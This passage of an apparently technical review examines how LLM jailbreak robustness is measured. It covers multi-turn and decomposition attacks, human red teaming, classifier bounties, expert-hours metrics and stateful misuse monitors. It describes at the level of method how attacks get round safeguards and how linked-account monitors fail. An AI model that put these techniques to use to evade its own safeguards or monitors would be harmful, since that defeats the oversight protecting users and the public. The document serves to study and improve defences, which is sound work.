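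Conversations often succeed at one turn but end with a reply that fails the same judge's test. Among conversations with a successful turn, this happened in 26.5% to 37.5% of cases for Foot-In-The-Door, depending on the judge and the set of goals. The range was 10.9% to 30.8% for SEMA, Feng and colleagues' earlier attacker, which sends seven prepared messages whatever the model replies. It was 3.7% to 13.4% for SEMA-Auto, which decides when to stop.

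The scoring rule can greatly change an attack's measured success rate. GOAT is an automated attacker that always uses its ten turns. Against Llama-3.1-8B, it succeeded on 5.0% of the HarmBench goals when only the last reply counted, and on 66.7% when a success in any of the ten replies counted. The model, attacker and judge were the same under both rules.

Final-turn scoring is reasonable for comparing attackers, but a safety case needs to score every turn. If a scammer gets a usable script at turn six and a refusal at turn ten, he still has the script. The uplift model depends on how many requests the product has answered, and the refusal doesn't reduce that number. Feng and colleagues accept that a later refusal cannot undo an earlier reply, and they report the any-turn rate separately.

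Any-turn scoring gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless replies, and its errors are independent, it will flag about 18% of harmless ten-turn conversations. People should therefore check a sample of the flagged replies. The turn limit also affects the measured success rate. Jigsaw Puzzle, an attack that splits a request into fragments and takes about eleven turns, had a final-turn success rate of 61.6% on GPT-4.1-mini. But only 28.9% of the goals had a successful reply within the first ten turns, because that limit often cut off the attack just before its last message.

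Neither rule replaces a judge that reads the whole conversation, which is still needed for harm spread over several acceptable replies.

Feng and colleagues suggest a benchmark for the any-turn rate. A conversational attacker with N turns should reach more goals than a single-prompt attacker with N attempts. If it doesn't, the tester could do better by sending more single prompts. This comparison would largely separate the effect of context from that of extra attempts. But their ten-attempt results are all for attackers that hold conversations, so they don't settle which of the two explains the attackers' success.

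### Conversations rewritten as single prompts

In the M2S experiment mentioned earlier, Ha and colleagues took 537 successful jailbreak conversations by human testers and turned each one into a single prompt in each of three formats. A version of GPT-4o scored the replies from 0 to 1 for harmfulness, and a score of 0.25 or more counted as a success.

| Model | Replayed conversation | Three single-prompt formats | Best of the three |
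|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.5% | 68.2% to 85.8% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 88.5% | 83.2% to 88.6% | 95.5% |
| Llama-3-70B | 67.0% | 59.2% to 63.1% | 70.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 80.1% | 86.8% to 88.8% | 95.9% |

The paper's main claim, that single prompts beat conversations on every model, relies on the last column, where the single prompt gets three tries and the conversation gets one. Ha and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers can't always pick the best format. Individually, the formats beat the conversation in six of twelve comparisons, one of them by a tenth of a point.

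The single prompts also had an advantage in scoring. They asked the model to answer all the questions in order, so the judge saw the early answers as well as the last. For the conversations, the judge saw only the final reply. A harmful early answer could therefore raise the score of a single prompt but not of a conversation. Replies with the maximum harm score of 1 were less common with single prompts in ten of the twelve comparisons.

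A single prompt containing all the questions often kept most of the conversation's effect. On GPT-4o and Mistral-7B it frequently worked better than the conversation, even though the attacker saw no reply before asking the last question. This is evidence that attackers don't always need a real conversation. It is weaker evidence about the role of context, because the model still answers the early questions before the last one, and those answers become part of the text it is continuing, much as they would in a conversation.

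Single-prompt suites should therefore include conversations rewritten as single prompts, because a suite of short, direct requests probably underestimates what a single message can do. But passing the enlarged suite wouldn't show that a model resists conversations. On Llama-3-70B, all three formats succeeded less often than the conversation, so a developer who tested only the rewritten versions would have underestimated the success rate by 4 to 8 percentage points. The models tested date from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently.

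Filters may also react differently to the two forms. Ha and colleagues gave both to Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, and it was somewhat more likely to recognise an attack when the whole attack was in a single prompt. It let through 66.1% of the original conversations and 56.6% to 58.5% of the single prompts, depending on the format. The paper concludes that single prompts evade the filter better, but that is true only if the best of the three formats is counted for each conversation, which gives 71.0%.

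### Evidence that the history matters

Other results suggest that the exchange itself helps attackers. Zhang and colleagues started with Crescendo and replaced one component at a time with the equivalent from another attack. Replacing the component that writes messages lowered the success rate the most. Changing how the attack revised failed messages or decided when to retry had moderate effects. The two strongest attacks, Crescendo and X-Teaming, both write each message after reading the previous reply. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this may be why they work better, though the attacks also differ in other ways.

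A comparison of SEMA with SEMA-Auto, which reads the replies, supports this. On Llama-3.1-8B, which both attackers had trained against, SEMA scored slightly higher on AdvBench, another set of harmful requests (79.0% against 77.5%). On DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which neither had trained against, SEMA scored 54.8% and SEMA-Auto 76.0%. Reading the replies seems to matter most against an unfamiliar model, perhaps because training already fits the attacker's plan to a familiar model's likely replies. The two attackers also started from different language models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reading replies.

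A new model may therefore look more robust than an older one only because the developer's scripted conversations were written to fit the older model's replies.

These results show that the attacker benefits from seeing the replies, but not that the model's refusals weaken as the conversation gets longer. The timing of successes doesn't settle this either. Averaged over five models, SEMA had reached 75.3% of the HarmBench goals within three turns and 83.8% by the end of its seven. If the five models behaved like a single model, its chance of success on goals it hadn't yet reached was about 37% per turn in the first three turns and 10% per turn after that. Although this chance fell as context accumulated, context could still have helped, because the goals left after three turns are the hard ones.

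Longer conversations can go badly for an attacker. Feng and colleagues examined replies that came close to success in conversations run by a model they had not yet trained to attack. After the next turn, the score was lower in 65.7% of cases and higher in 23.1%. Some decline is expected, because an unusually high score is often followed by a more ordinary one. Feng and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to the attacker, which drifted from its goal when the target offered safer alternatives and tended to repeat itself. Context doesn't automatically weaken refusals, and an unskilled attacker may fail to build on a near-success.

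A more direct test would send the same message with and without its history. Chain of Attack does this while it runs, comparing the target's reply with its reply to the same message in an empty conversation to measure what the context contributed. TRACE, another trained attacker in Feng and colleagues' comparison, leaves out one turn at a time during training to estimate how much each turn contributed to the outcome. Both use these measurements to improve the attack, but developers could use the same technique to find out why their models fail.

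For the romance scam, a tester could send the last question in four settings:

- in a new conversation
- after the three real exchanges
- after three harmless exchanges of the same length
- after the scammer's three earlier messages, with refusals in place of the model's friendly replies

If the question works only after the real exchanges, the content of those exchanges matters. If it also works after the harmless ones, length or a friendly tone may be enough. If it stops working when refusals replace the friendly replies, the model is probably following its own earlier behaviour. The tester should repeat each version many times, because a single success could be luck.

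### Errors made by attacking models

The result of an automated test also depends on how capable the attacking model is. Against GPT-6 Astra, the eight attacks that Feng and colleagues ran without special training succeeded on between 0% and 6.3% of the HarmBench goals. After training against this model, TRACE reached 3.8%, SEMA 26.4% and SEMA-Auto 38.4%. A developer who had run only the first eight attacks and TRACE could have accurately reported that all nine, including one trained against this model, stayed below 7%, but would have missed the much larger weakness that SEMA and SEMA-Auto exposed.

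The best attack also varies from model to model. Zhang and colleagues measured a success rate of 21.4% for Crescendo and 0.6% for X-Teaming on Claude Haiku 4.5, but 68.6% for Crescendo and 74.2% for X-Teaming on Llama-3-70B. They then combined Crescendo's way of writing messages with X-Teaming's revisions and retries, and the combined attack beat both on 19 of 21 models. On GPT-5, for example, it reached 38.7%, compared with 25.2% and 32.7% for the two original attacks. The two exceptions were Claude models, on which plain Crescendo did better. A list of published attacks can therefore omit a stronger attack that anyone could build by combining parts of them.

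The combined attack also worked against three automated defences, including one designed for conversations. It succeeded 79.1% to 84.1% of the time on a protected Llama-3-70B and 80.4% to 86.2% of the time on a protected GPT-4o, close to the rates without protection. But a single judge scored all the results for the combined attack on the 21 models, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain.

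Attacking models can also lose track of the goal. The untrained attacker in Feng and colleagues' experiments tended to drift from the harmful request towards harmless ones. It stopped after 35.0% of outright refusals and continued after 56.9% of replies that fulfilled the request but included a disclaimer. Reversing the order of "continue" and "stop" in its instructions could change how often it stopped from 3.9% to 44%. A human tester would be unlikely to be so sensitive to that order.

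These errors usually make the target look safer. If the attacker drifts to a harmless subject, the judge records a failed attack, and the success rate falls as though the target had resisted. Testers should therefore read a sample of the failed conversations and report how often the attacker was still pursuing its goal at the end. They could also run the same attacker against a model known to be easy to jailbreak. If the attacker fails there too, its failures against the developer's model are little evidence of how well that model's safeguards work.

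## Red teaming of defended systems by people

Human testers cost more than automated attackers, but they are less likely to drift from the goal or stop after one refusal. In August 2024 the data company Scale AI compared the two in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*. Its red teamers talked with four defended models, three of which had withstood most automated single-prompt attacks, and often got harmful answers within about 15 minutes. The models are old now, but later red teaming has had the same measurement problems.

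### Scale AI's comparison of people and programs

Scale AI used 240 harmful behaviours from HarmBench to test four defences, each built on the same small model, Llama-3-8B. Two of them, RR and CYGNET, disrupt the model's internal processing when it starts to produce harmful content. LAT trains the model to stay safe under disturbances to its internal state, and DERTA trains it to stop partway through a reply and refuse. The models ran without filters or account monitoring.

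The red teamers worked through a chat interface, so they couldn't see the model's internals or edit its replies. Each had up to 30 minutes per behaviour. If the first person only partly succeeded, a second started from scratch, and a third could try if a reviewer rejected a claimed success. A jailbreak counted only if a human reviewer and GPT-4o both accepted it. GPT-4o rejected between 6% and 12% of the jailbreaks that people had approved, so the human success rates are somewhat conservative.

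The six automated attacks all used a single turn, and two of them needed access to the model's internals.

| Defence | Best automated attack | At least one automated attack | People | Average minutes per human success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 5.4% | 8.3% | 51.7% | 13.9 |
| LAT | 5.8% | 10.0% | 75.4% | 17.3 |
| DERTA | 35.0% | 68.3% | 87.9% | 12.6 |
| CYGNET | 0% | 0% | 70.4% | 16.5 |

The automated results for CYGNET come from the paper that introduced it, and Scale AI warns against comparing them directly with its own results. The study's best-known claim is that people succeeded more than 70% of the time against defences with single-digit automated success rates. This holds for LAT and CYGNET, but people succeeded less often against RR, and at least one automated attack had already succeeded against DERTA on most behaviours.

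Scale AI notes that a lower success rate didn't necessarily go with a longer or shorter average time. RR resisted people best, yet successes against it came faster than against LAT or CYGNET. The likely reason is that the averages leave out the failures. Suppose every behaviour that defeated the team cost one full 30-minute session. The time spent per success is then

average minutes per success + 30 × failures / successes

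which comes to about 17 minutes for DERTA, 27 for LAT, 29 for CYGNET and 42 for RR. That is also the order of the success rates. The exact figures depend on how long people really spent on their failures, but a developer who averages only the successes will underestimate how long attackers need.

### What the comparison leaves open

About 92% of the successful HarmBench attacks took more than one turn. Scale AI writes that these attacks "required" multiple turns, but nobody asked the same people to reach the same goals with single messages. The later M2S experiment rewrote these conversations as single prompts, and its results suggest that some of the attacks could have worked in one turn.

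The human attackers also had advantages unrelated to the number of turns. Most had tested at least three frontier language models before those models were released. Up to three people could work on one behaviour, with no limit on the number of messages, and they could change the model's temperature. A fairer experiment would give the same people the same 30 minutes but limit them to single-turn prompts, and would add automated multi-turn attacks. Scale AI suggests both for future work. It left out Crescendo, the closest automated equivalent, because no code was available at the time.

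The experiment shows that success rates for automated single-prompt attacks can poorly predict how successful human attackers will be, but it can't establish how much of the difference between the two is due to longer conversations.

Comments from the red teamers suggest that the conversation history sometimes helped the defender. One nonsensical reply from RR spoiled the rest of the conversation, so the red teamers had to restart or go back to an earlier point. DERTA was easier to persuade after a refusal. On CYGNET's public chat site, a triggered defence ended the conversation, but the API let the red teamers continue and elicit 17 more behaviours, which would have raised the success rate from 70.4% to 77.5%. A test through an API can therefore miss a safeguard that exists only in the chat product.

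Lack of subject knowledge also limited the red teamers. In a separate experiment, Scale AI used 43 biosecurity questions and a model trained to forget dangerous knowledge. The red teamers had no technical background in biosecurity and struggled to succeed within 30 minutes, so Scale AI removed the time limit and stopped after 240 hours in total. Their success rate was still 25.6 percentage points higher than that of the six automated attacks combined. Scale AI suspects that subject experts would do better, so a threat model should specify an attacker's subject knowledge separately from skill at jailbreaking.

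Scale AI released 537 successful attack conversations with 2,912 prompts. The success rates in the table imply about 685 successes on HarmBench alone, but Scale AI removed many that concerned biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. A developer who replays the released set will therefore under-test some of the harms that matter most to a safety case.

### Bounties and classifiers that read the conversation

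Since then, red teamers have increasingly attacked models guarded by classifiers. Anthropic pays outsiders for jailbreaks of such systems. Its earlier design, described in *Constitutional Classifiers*, used one classifier for the user's prompts and another for the model's replies. Further testing showed that attackers could scatter parts of a harmful request through a longer text and have the model put them together. They could also get the model to answer in coded language that looked harmless to a classifier that hadn't seen the prompt.

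Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced this pair with a single classifier that evaluates each reply as the model writes it, along with the preceding conversation. Both weaknesses can appear in a single message, so gradual escalation wasn't the reason for the change. But such a classifier can also detect what earlier turns add to a request, as in the romance-scam conversation, provided its developer has trained it to recognise the relevant harm. Anthropic trained this one to recognise help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

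Participants in the bounty received eight questions about such weapons and looked for one method that would get detailed answers to all of them. The maximum reward was between $25,000 and $35,000, depending on the campaign. An automated grader compared each answer with what the model would have written without safeguards, and passed the answer if it met at least half as many criteria. Anthropic calls a method a high-risk vulnerability if it gets passing answers to at least six of the eight questions.

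| System | Queries from red teamers | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per thousand queries | Methods that answered all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.01871 | 4 |
| One classifier that reads replies in context | 226,000 | 2 | 0.00885 | 1 |
| Two-stage version, with a cheap first check | 569,000 | 5 | 0.00878 | 0 |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 0.00505 | 0 |

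The rate fell by a factor of 2.1 when Anthropic introduced the classifier that reads replies in context (the paper's introduction gives 2.2). With so few discoveries, this is weak evidence of improvement. If both systems had the same underlying rate, a result at least this favourable to the new one would occur about a quarter of the time. The new classifier also checked replies with a larger language model than the old one did, so part of any improvement may come from the model's size. Cunningham and colleagues don't report the successful attacks by number of turns, so the fall doesn't measure resistance to multi-turn attacks.

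For the last two campaigns, Anthropic also replaced half of the questions and changed the rewards. The number of queries is a poor measure of how hard people searched. In the production campaign, participants sent about 198,000 queries in an estimated 1,736 hours, or nearly two a minute. Someone running a script can add thousands of queries with little thought, which lowers the rate per query without making the system any safer.

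The production version checks the model's internal signals first and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier. It flagged 0.05% of queries in a month-long trial on real traffic and needs far less computing power than the earlier systems. This matters to a safety case because a developer is more likely to keep a safeguard running if it uses little computing power and rarely blocks honest users.

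Cunningham and colleagues also found that bugs in the surrounding infrastructure can work as jailbreaks. A red team that tests only the classifier would miss these bugs, so red teaming also has to cover the product as users receive it.

### Hours of expert effort

The UK AI Security Institute measures how long its own experts need to break a system. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, covered by UKTN (2025), compares two systems released six months apart. On the first, the experts needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse, using a weakness that was already public. On the second, they needed more than seven hours and had to invent a new method. The institute describes this as a 40-fold increase in the time required.

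The comparison involves only two systems and one kind of harm. The institute found that other kinds were often much less well protected. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies, one of its researchers, describes a model that took about five hours to break for biological misuse but 10 minutes for other harmful content. More capable models weren't reliably harder to break. Across the models in a public attack competition, differences in scores on a science test explained only about 10% of the differences in robustness. The report covers systems released up to October 2025, and by then the institute had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested.

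The number of hours an attack takes is often more useful to a safety case than its success rate because a threat model can compare those hours with the time an attacker is willing to spend. Suppose attempts on one product take a minute each and succeed 1% of the time, while attempts on another take a full day and succeed 10% of the time. An attacker needs 100 minutes on average to break the first and 10 days to break the second, so the first is much less protected despite its lower success rate. Hours are also closer to the evasion time in the institute's uplift model, although a universal jailbreak only has to be found once and may then work for many requests.

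But a developer still has to decide whose hours to count. The person who found the one high-risk vulnerability in Anthropic's production system reported spending 30 hours on it. All participants together spent about 1,736 hours, nearly 60 times as long. If the participants were equally skilled and the finder was lucky, the total is a better guide to how long one attacker would need. If the finder was unusually skilled, an equally skilled attacker might need only 30 hours.

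The smaller figure is the cautious choice, especially if attackers can share what they find. The first system the institute tested took only 10 minutes to break because someone else had already done the work and published it. An attack may therefore take far less time a month later than it did when measured before release.

The institute expects that a novice would take far longer than its experts' seven hours to develop a similar attack, but it doesn't estimate how much longer. A safety case could use the expert time as a cautious lower limit for a novice who has to develop their own method, but it would need a separate estimate for one who buys or copies a jailbreak.

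A jailbreak may also reduce the quality of the answers. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 with two attacks of the kind that had beaten the older classifiers. Its accuracy on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one attack and to 49% with the other. By contrast, answers obtained with the universal jailbreaks that the AI Security Institute found were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. Red teamers should therefore report the quality of the answers along with the hours spent, since an attack that takes a week is less worrying if it yields poor advice than if it yields expert advice.

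### A minimum standard based on fixed attacks

On 29 July 2026 the research nonprofit FAR.AI launched a public leaderboard that compares models from different developers under the same conditions. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, and combined them into complete attacks. The techniques include ways of framing a request, changes to its format, and six fixed follow-up messages. There are more than 100 million valid combinations, so they tested 1,000 chosen at random and 500 that an experienced red teamer put together.

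They count an attack as a universal jailbreak if it works on at least 75% of 72 harmful requests in one of five areas, such as biological threats or cyberattacks. To save money, they first try each attack on eight requests per area and continue only if it works on at least four. The table gives the results for the four flagship models.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-built attacks | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
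|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

The expert's attacks on Grok and Gemini were many times more likely to work than the random ones, even though the expert hadn't tailored them to either model. Both sets of attacks mostly exploited the same weak areas, so the random search was a good guide to where these two models were vulnerable, but it understated how vulnerable they were.

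A product meets FAR.AI's Minimal Standard if none of these known or easily discovered attacks reliably works. Failing is strong evidence that the product's safeguards are weak, because the testers have found attacks that work. It doesn't show how much harm would follow, though, because Timm and colleagues didn't directly check whether the answers were accurate or how much they would help.

Passing is much weaker evidence. By the rule of three, if none of 1,000 random attacks succeeds, we can be 95% confident that at most about 0.3% of such attacks are universal jailbreaks. But 0.3% of 100 million attacks is 300,000. An attacker who learns from the replies doesn't have to find one by chance. Timm and colleagues left out such adaptive attacks because running them at this scale would cost too much. The leaderboard includes some conversations, but the follow-up message is the same whatever the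 model replies.

The scoring also understates how often attacks succeed. The automated judges missed 23.6% of the jailbreaks that human labellers marked as successful. If the misses were spread evenly, an attack that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69% and wouldn't count as universal. The misses are probably more common among borderline answers, so the distortion may be smaller. An attack that works on half the requests wouldn't count as universal even with perfect scoring, though it might be enough for a particular attacker.

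The dollar figures estimate only what a search would cost someone who already has FAR.AI's tools and picks attacks at random. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes the results as "a floor, not a clean bill of health". This kind of search would probably fail on a budget below $14,000, but an expert with a better method might succeed for less.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's newer models may also do well on the leaderboard partly because their developers had already worked on weaknesses that the testers at FAR.AI know how to find. *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025) reports that FAR.AI had found critical vulnerabilities in GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 and helped the two companies address them. If so, the improvement is real, but the scores are weaker evidence of how well the models resist people who use other methods.

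*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) also applies known jailbreak techniques to standard prompts. It distinguishes a model's safety on ordinary harmful prompts from its resistance to jailbreaks, because two systems with similar scores on the first can differ greatly on the second. Tests like these take little effort and are useful for checking every new release. Grok 4.5, for example, had none of the 10 biological jailbreaks that expert-built attacks had found in Grok 4.3, but it had at least as many jailbreaks as Grok 4.3 in each of the other four areas.

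### Why a failed search is weak evidence

A failed search for jailbreaks should reassure a developer more if the search was likely to find any that existed. Suppose reviewers start out 90% confident that a product has a universal jailbreak, which is reasonable given the AI Security Institute's record of finding them. If the red team had a 50% chance of finding it and didn't, the reviewers should still be about 82% confident that it exists. If the red team had a 90% chance, the reviewers should still be about 47% confident.

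Developers can estimate that chance by running the same kind of search on a system with known weaknesses. Anthropic's bounty campaigns allow a rough version of this. In 695,000 queries to the oldest system, participants found four methods that got it to answer all eight questions. At that rate, 198,000 queries to the production version would have produced about one such method on average, and none about a third of the time. The absence of a universal jailbreak in that campaign is therefore compatible with no improvement over the oldest system.

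The two-stage version received 569,000 queries. At the old rate, participants would have found about three universal jailbreaks, and the chance of finding none would have been only about 4%. That looks like better evidence, even allowing for the changes to the questions and rewards, but it is limited to what the bounty's participants could do. Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks in this system, with substantial effort and automated tools.

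A safety case can still use a failed search for a jailbreak as a lower limit on the effort needed to find one, for example "no universal jailbreak in 1,700 hours of work by bounty participants". The claim should specify the participants' skills, tools and rewards, because each could change the result.

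## Attacks spread over several conversations, models or tool calls

A red team that spends 1,700 hours on a product can still miss a threat if it judges each conversation separately. As a harmless example, suppose a girl wants to know what she is getting for her birthday, and her family has agreed not to tell her. She asks her father whether it has to stand near a socket, her mother how much floor space to clear, and her brother whether the neighbours will mind the noise. All three answer honestly without naming the present, but from their combined answers she is fairly sure that it's an electric drum kit.

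A decomposition attack splits a harmful task into harmless-looking parts. If the attacker uses a new conversation, a new account or another company's model for each part, no single conversation reveals the harmful task. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) distinguishes such attacks from "direct harm", in which at least one message achieves a harmful aim by itself.

### Measuring what the attacker gains

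A decomposition attack should be evaluated by the attacker's total gain, which is what he learned or achieved over all the conversations, accounts and models he used, compared with what he could have managed without the product.

Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, measure this gain with multiple-choice questions about hazardous subjects. They record the probability that an attacking model assigns to the correct answer before (p₀) and after (p₁) it questions a guarded model. The gain, which they call impermissible information leakage, is

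IIL = p₁ × log(p₁ / p₀)

Multiplying by p₁ gives little weight to gains that leave the attacker ignorant. With natural logarithms, a rise from 10% to 90% scores 1.98, while a rise from 0.1% to 0.9% scores only 0.02, although the probability grows ninefold in both cases.

In their experiment, small attacking models questioned a larger model behind a filter that checked both questions and answers. On biology questions, an attacker based on Mistral 7B gained 0.95 on average by splitting the question and 0.43 with PAIR, an automated jailbreak that tries to get the forbidden question answered directly. An attacker who started with a blind guess among four options would end up about 81% sure of the correct answer with the first score and about 55% sure with the second. Splitting also set off the filter less often, 0.34 times per attack compared with 1.15 for PAIR. The results for chemistry and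 for a second attacking model were in the same direction, though one of the four differences could easily be due to chance.

An attack success rate would miss much of this gain, because it counts forbidden replies and the attacker doesn't need any.

### Combining a strong model with a weak one

An attacker can also use one model for the difficult parts of a task and another for the parts the first would refuse. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, tested this on 300 tasks that called for a working program with a deliberate security flaw. A strong model wrote a secure program, a harmless request, and a weaker model that was less likely to refuse added the flaw. GPT-4 judged the results.

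| Weaker model | Alone, one prompt | Alone, task split up | Combined with Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 4.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 2.0% | 3.3% | 42.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 24.3% | 17.0% | 49.7% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3% | 16.3% | 31.3% |

Claude 3 Opus scored 0% alone because it refused. Testing each model alone would therefore have made both Claude and Llama 2 70B look safe. The middle column of percentages is a control in which one model does all the parts. Splitting the task barely helped Llama 2 70B until a stronger model did the difficult part.

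Jones and colleagues acknowledge that they relied on an automated judge and on tasks written by a language model. They found that attacks generally succeeded more often as the quality of both models rose, and they recommend continuing such tests for as long as a model is available. Otherwise, a safety case could go out of date when another company releases a new model.

*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) presents a revised version of the benchmark mentioned earlier. The researchers tried to select questions that an attacker needs the strong model to answer. They kept 50 biology questions that weak models usually got wrong, that models with safeguards refused, and that strong models without safeguards could answer. Each attack could call the strong model up to twelve times per question. The table gives the share of correct answers for four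 of the seven models.

| Strong model | Asked directly | Best of four jailbreaks | Best decomposition attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 50.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 82.0% |

With only 50 questions, differences of a few points mean little, but the gap for GPT-5 is large. Crescendo, one of the four jailbreaks, works through a conversation and reached only 13.0% on GPT-5. A developer who tested single prompts and conversations but not decomposition would have missed most of the model's weakness. On Gemini, jailbreaks worked at least as well as decomposition, so an attacker had no need to split a request.

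The figures somewhat overstate the uplift. The weak model did about as well as guessing, which would give 25% with four options, so the gain from GPT-5 was closer to 25 points than 50. The gain seems to come from getting round refusals, since splitting up questions that the strong model was willing to answer directly made the results worse.

The attack also works on longer tasks. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) had GPT-oss-120B supervise several copies of the stronger GPT-5.2 on difficult security exercises. Each copy received a narrow task but not the overall aim. GPT-oss-120B solved none of the exercises alone and 36.7% to 40.0% as a supervisor. However, it used simpler software when working alone, so better organisation may account for part of the rise.

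### Whether someone who can split a task needs help

An attacker who knows which harmless questions add up to a dangerous plan may already know most of the plan, so the answers might save him only a few hours of research. Jones and colleagues partly accept this objection. They agree that an attacker's success with a model shows nothing if he could have produced the harmful result himself, but argue that the model's help matters when he wants to automate the work or when the task is beyond human ability.

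In their results, the answer depends heavily on the attacker. Claude 3 Opus added about 41 percentage points to Llama 2 70B's success rate but only 6 to Mixtral's, because Mixtral could already do a quarter of the tasks. Llama 2 13B gained only 4 points, so an attacker can also be too weak to use the help.

In the 2025 benchmark, a small model that couldn't answer the questions could still split them up usefully, which is evidence against the strong form of the objection. But choosing among listed answers is easier than carrying out a plan, and a language model may be better than a novice at thinking of sub-questions. Brown and colleagues describe weak models as imperfect substitutes for people.

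An uplift trial could test the objection on people. The developer would choose a harmless task of similar difficulty and set its safeguards to treat that task as forbidden, much as Brown and colleagues did with their security exercises. It would then randomly assign novices to four groups, all with web search and a weak open-weight model. In this invented example, the last column is the share who complete the task.

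| Additional help | Completed the task |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| The product with its safeguards | 12% |
| The product with its safeguards, and a ready-made list of sub-questions | 35% |
| The product without safeguards | 40% |

With these results, the objection would hold for novices working alone, who gain only 2 points from the guarded product. But if one skilled person published a list of sub-questions, everyone else would be able to get most of what the safeguards withhold. If the third group had also stayed near 10%, the developer could treat decomposition as a minor threat for this kind of task. With 100 people per group, the margin of error on the 2-point difference would be about ±9 points, so the trial could rule out a large uplift but not a small one.

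### Safeguards that keep state

A stateless safeguard evaluates each request alone, while a stateful one also uses a record of earlier requests. In the 2025 benchmark, Brown and colleagues compared the two by their AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a random harmful case above a random harmless one, which is 0.5 for guessing. Llama Guard, applied to one prompt at a time, scored 0.71 on jailbreaks but only 0.60 on the parts of decomposition attacks. Training it on examples of these attacks raised the scores to 0.89 and 0.76, respectively.

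The stateful version keeps up to 30 of the most suspicious prompts from a user's whole history and judges them together. With a larger Llama model as the judge, the AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.86. False alarms still increased considerably when harmful users also asked many harmless questions.

This defence requires all the questions to come from one identifiable user. *Magnet* (2026) also argues for tracking what each user has accumulated, after comparing tasks delivered in one message, over several turns and over several sessions. Fewer of the failed attacks were refusals as the task was spread more widely. For some models, though, spreading the task didn't meaningfully raise the success rate, so developers have to test their own model before assuming it is vulnerable.

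The 2026 monitor by Brown and colleagues checks for connections between accounts. It gives each request a suspicion score and groups it with similar requests from other users. Once a group contains enough suspicious material, a language model processes the related transcripts together and classifies whether they belong to one attack. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (2026) proposes a similar defence, which retrieves related requests before classifying a new one.

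Brown and colleagues tested a standard monitor that caught nearly all attacks within one context, but only about 20% of those spread over several accounts. A monitor that linked accounts caught distributed attacks about 30% earlier than standard monitoring and added almost no delay for about 99% of traffic. It also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because attackers reused variants of them across accounts.

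These tests mixed in 10 or 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, and the monitor's advantage shrank as harmless traffic grew. A real product probably has a much higher proportion of harmless conversations.

### What linking conversations costs

Wrongly flagged users can outnumber attackers. If 100 of a million accounts belong to attackers, and a monitor catches 90% of attackers while wrongly flagging 1% of everyone else, it flags 90 attackers and about 10,000 honest users. A developer can't ban every flagged account, and reviewing them by hand means staff read thousands of innocent people's conversations.

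In some attacks, a monitor has no way to link the requests. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares two situations in which a company receives exactly the same requests from the same apparent users. In one, the users are strangers, while in the other they pool their answers somewhere the company can't see. Any monitor that relies only on the requests must act the same way in both, because the requests don't show whether the users are pooling answers.

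The researchers tested ten defences on 91 tasks and 11,393 harmless requests for the same work. They allowed each defence to block at most 1% of those requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. Every defence either failed to stop the attacks or blocked too much. On kinds of task that were new to the defences, attackers succeeded at least 99% of the time on the first attempt and always within two attempts.

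Much of this result follows from arithmetic. The tasks had about four parts on average. If a defence may block only 1% of honest requests and can't distinguish an attacker's requests from them, it also blocks only 1% of the attacker's. All four parts then get through with probability 0.99⁴, or about 96%, without any retries.

Brown and colleagues' more encouraging results are consistent with this, because their monitor relies on the parts of an attack resembling each other in ways that ordinary requests mostly don't, while Sun and colleagues deliberately included honest requests for the same work. A developer therefore needs to know how often honest users ask for the pieces of the harmful task. Linking should work better for a task made of unusual pieces than for one made of everyday programming questions.

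Stronger identity checks would help the company link conversations across accounts, since it must know which accounts belong together. Brown and colleagues suggest that payment checks and banks' customer-identification rules could make extra accounts more expensive. Such checks exclude people who lack the right documents or have good reasons to stay anonymous. Linking also requires the company to store conversations and compare them across users, most of whom have done nothing wrong.

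The developer could instead limit how much anyone can learn. Glukhov and colleagues analyse a defence that withholds answers at random, and prove that it makes the product less useful. If one answer can leak at most 1 unit of forbidden information and the developer tolerates 0.5 units in total, the product could answer a single question half the time. If an attacker may ask ten questions and the leaks add up, each question may leak only 0.05 units on average, so the product could answer only 5% of the time. Honest users who ask the same questions would get equally few answers.

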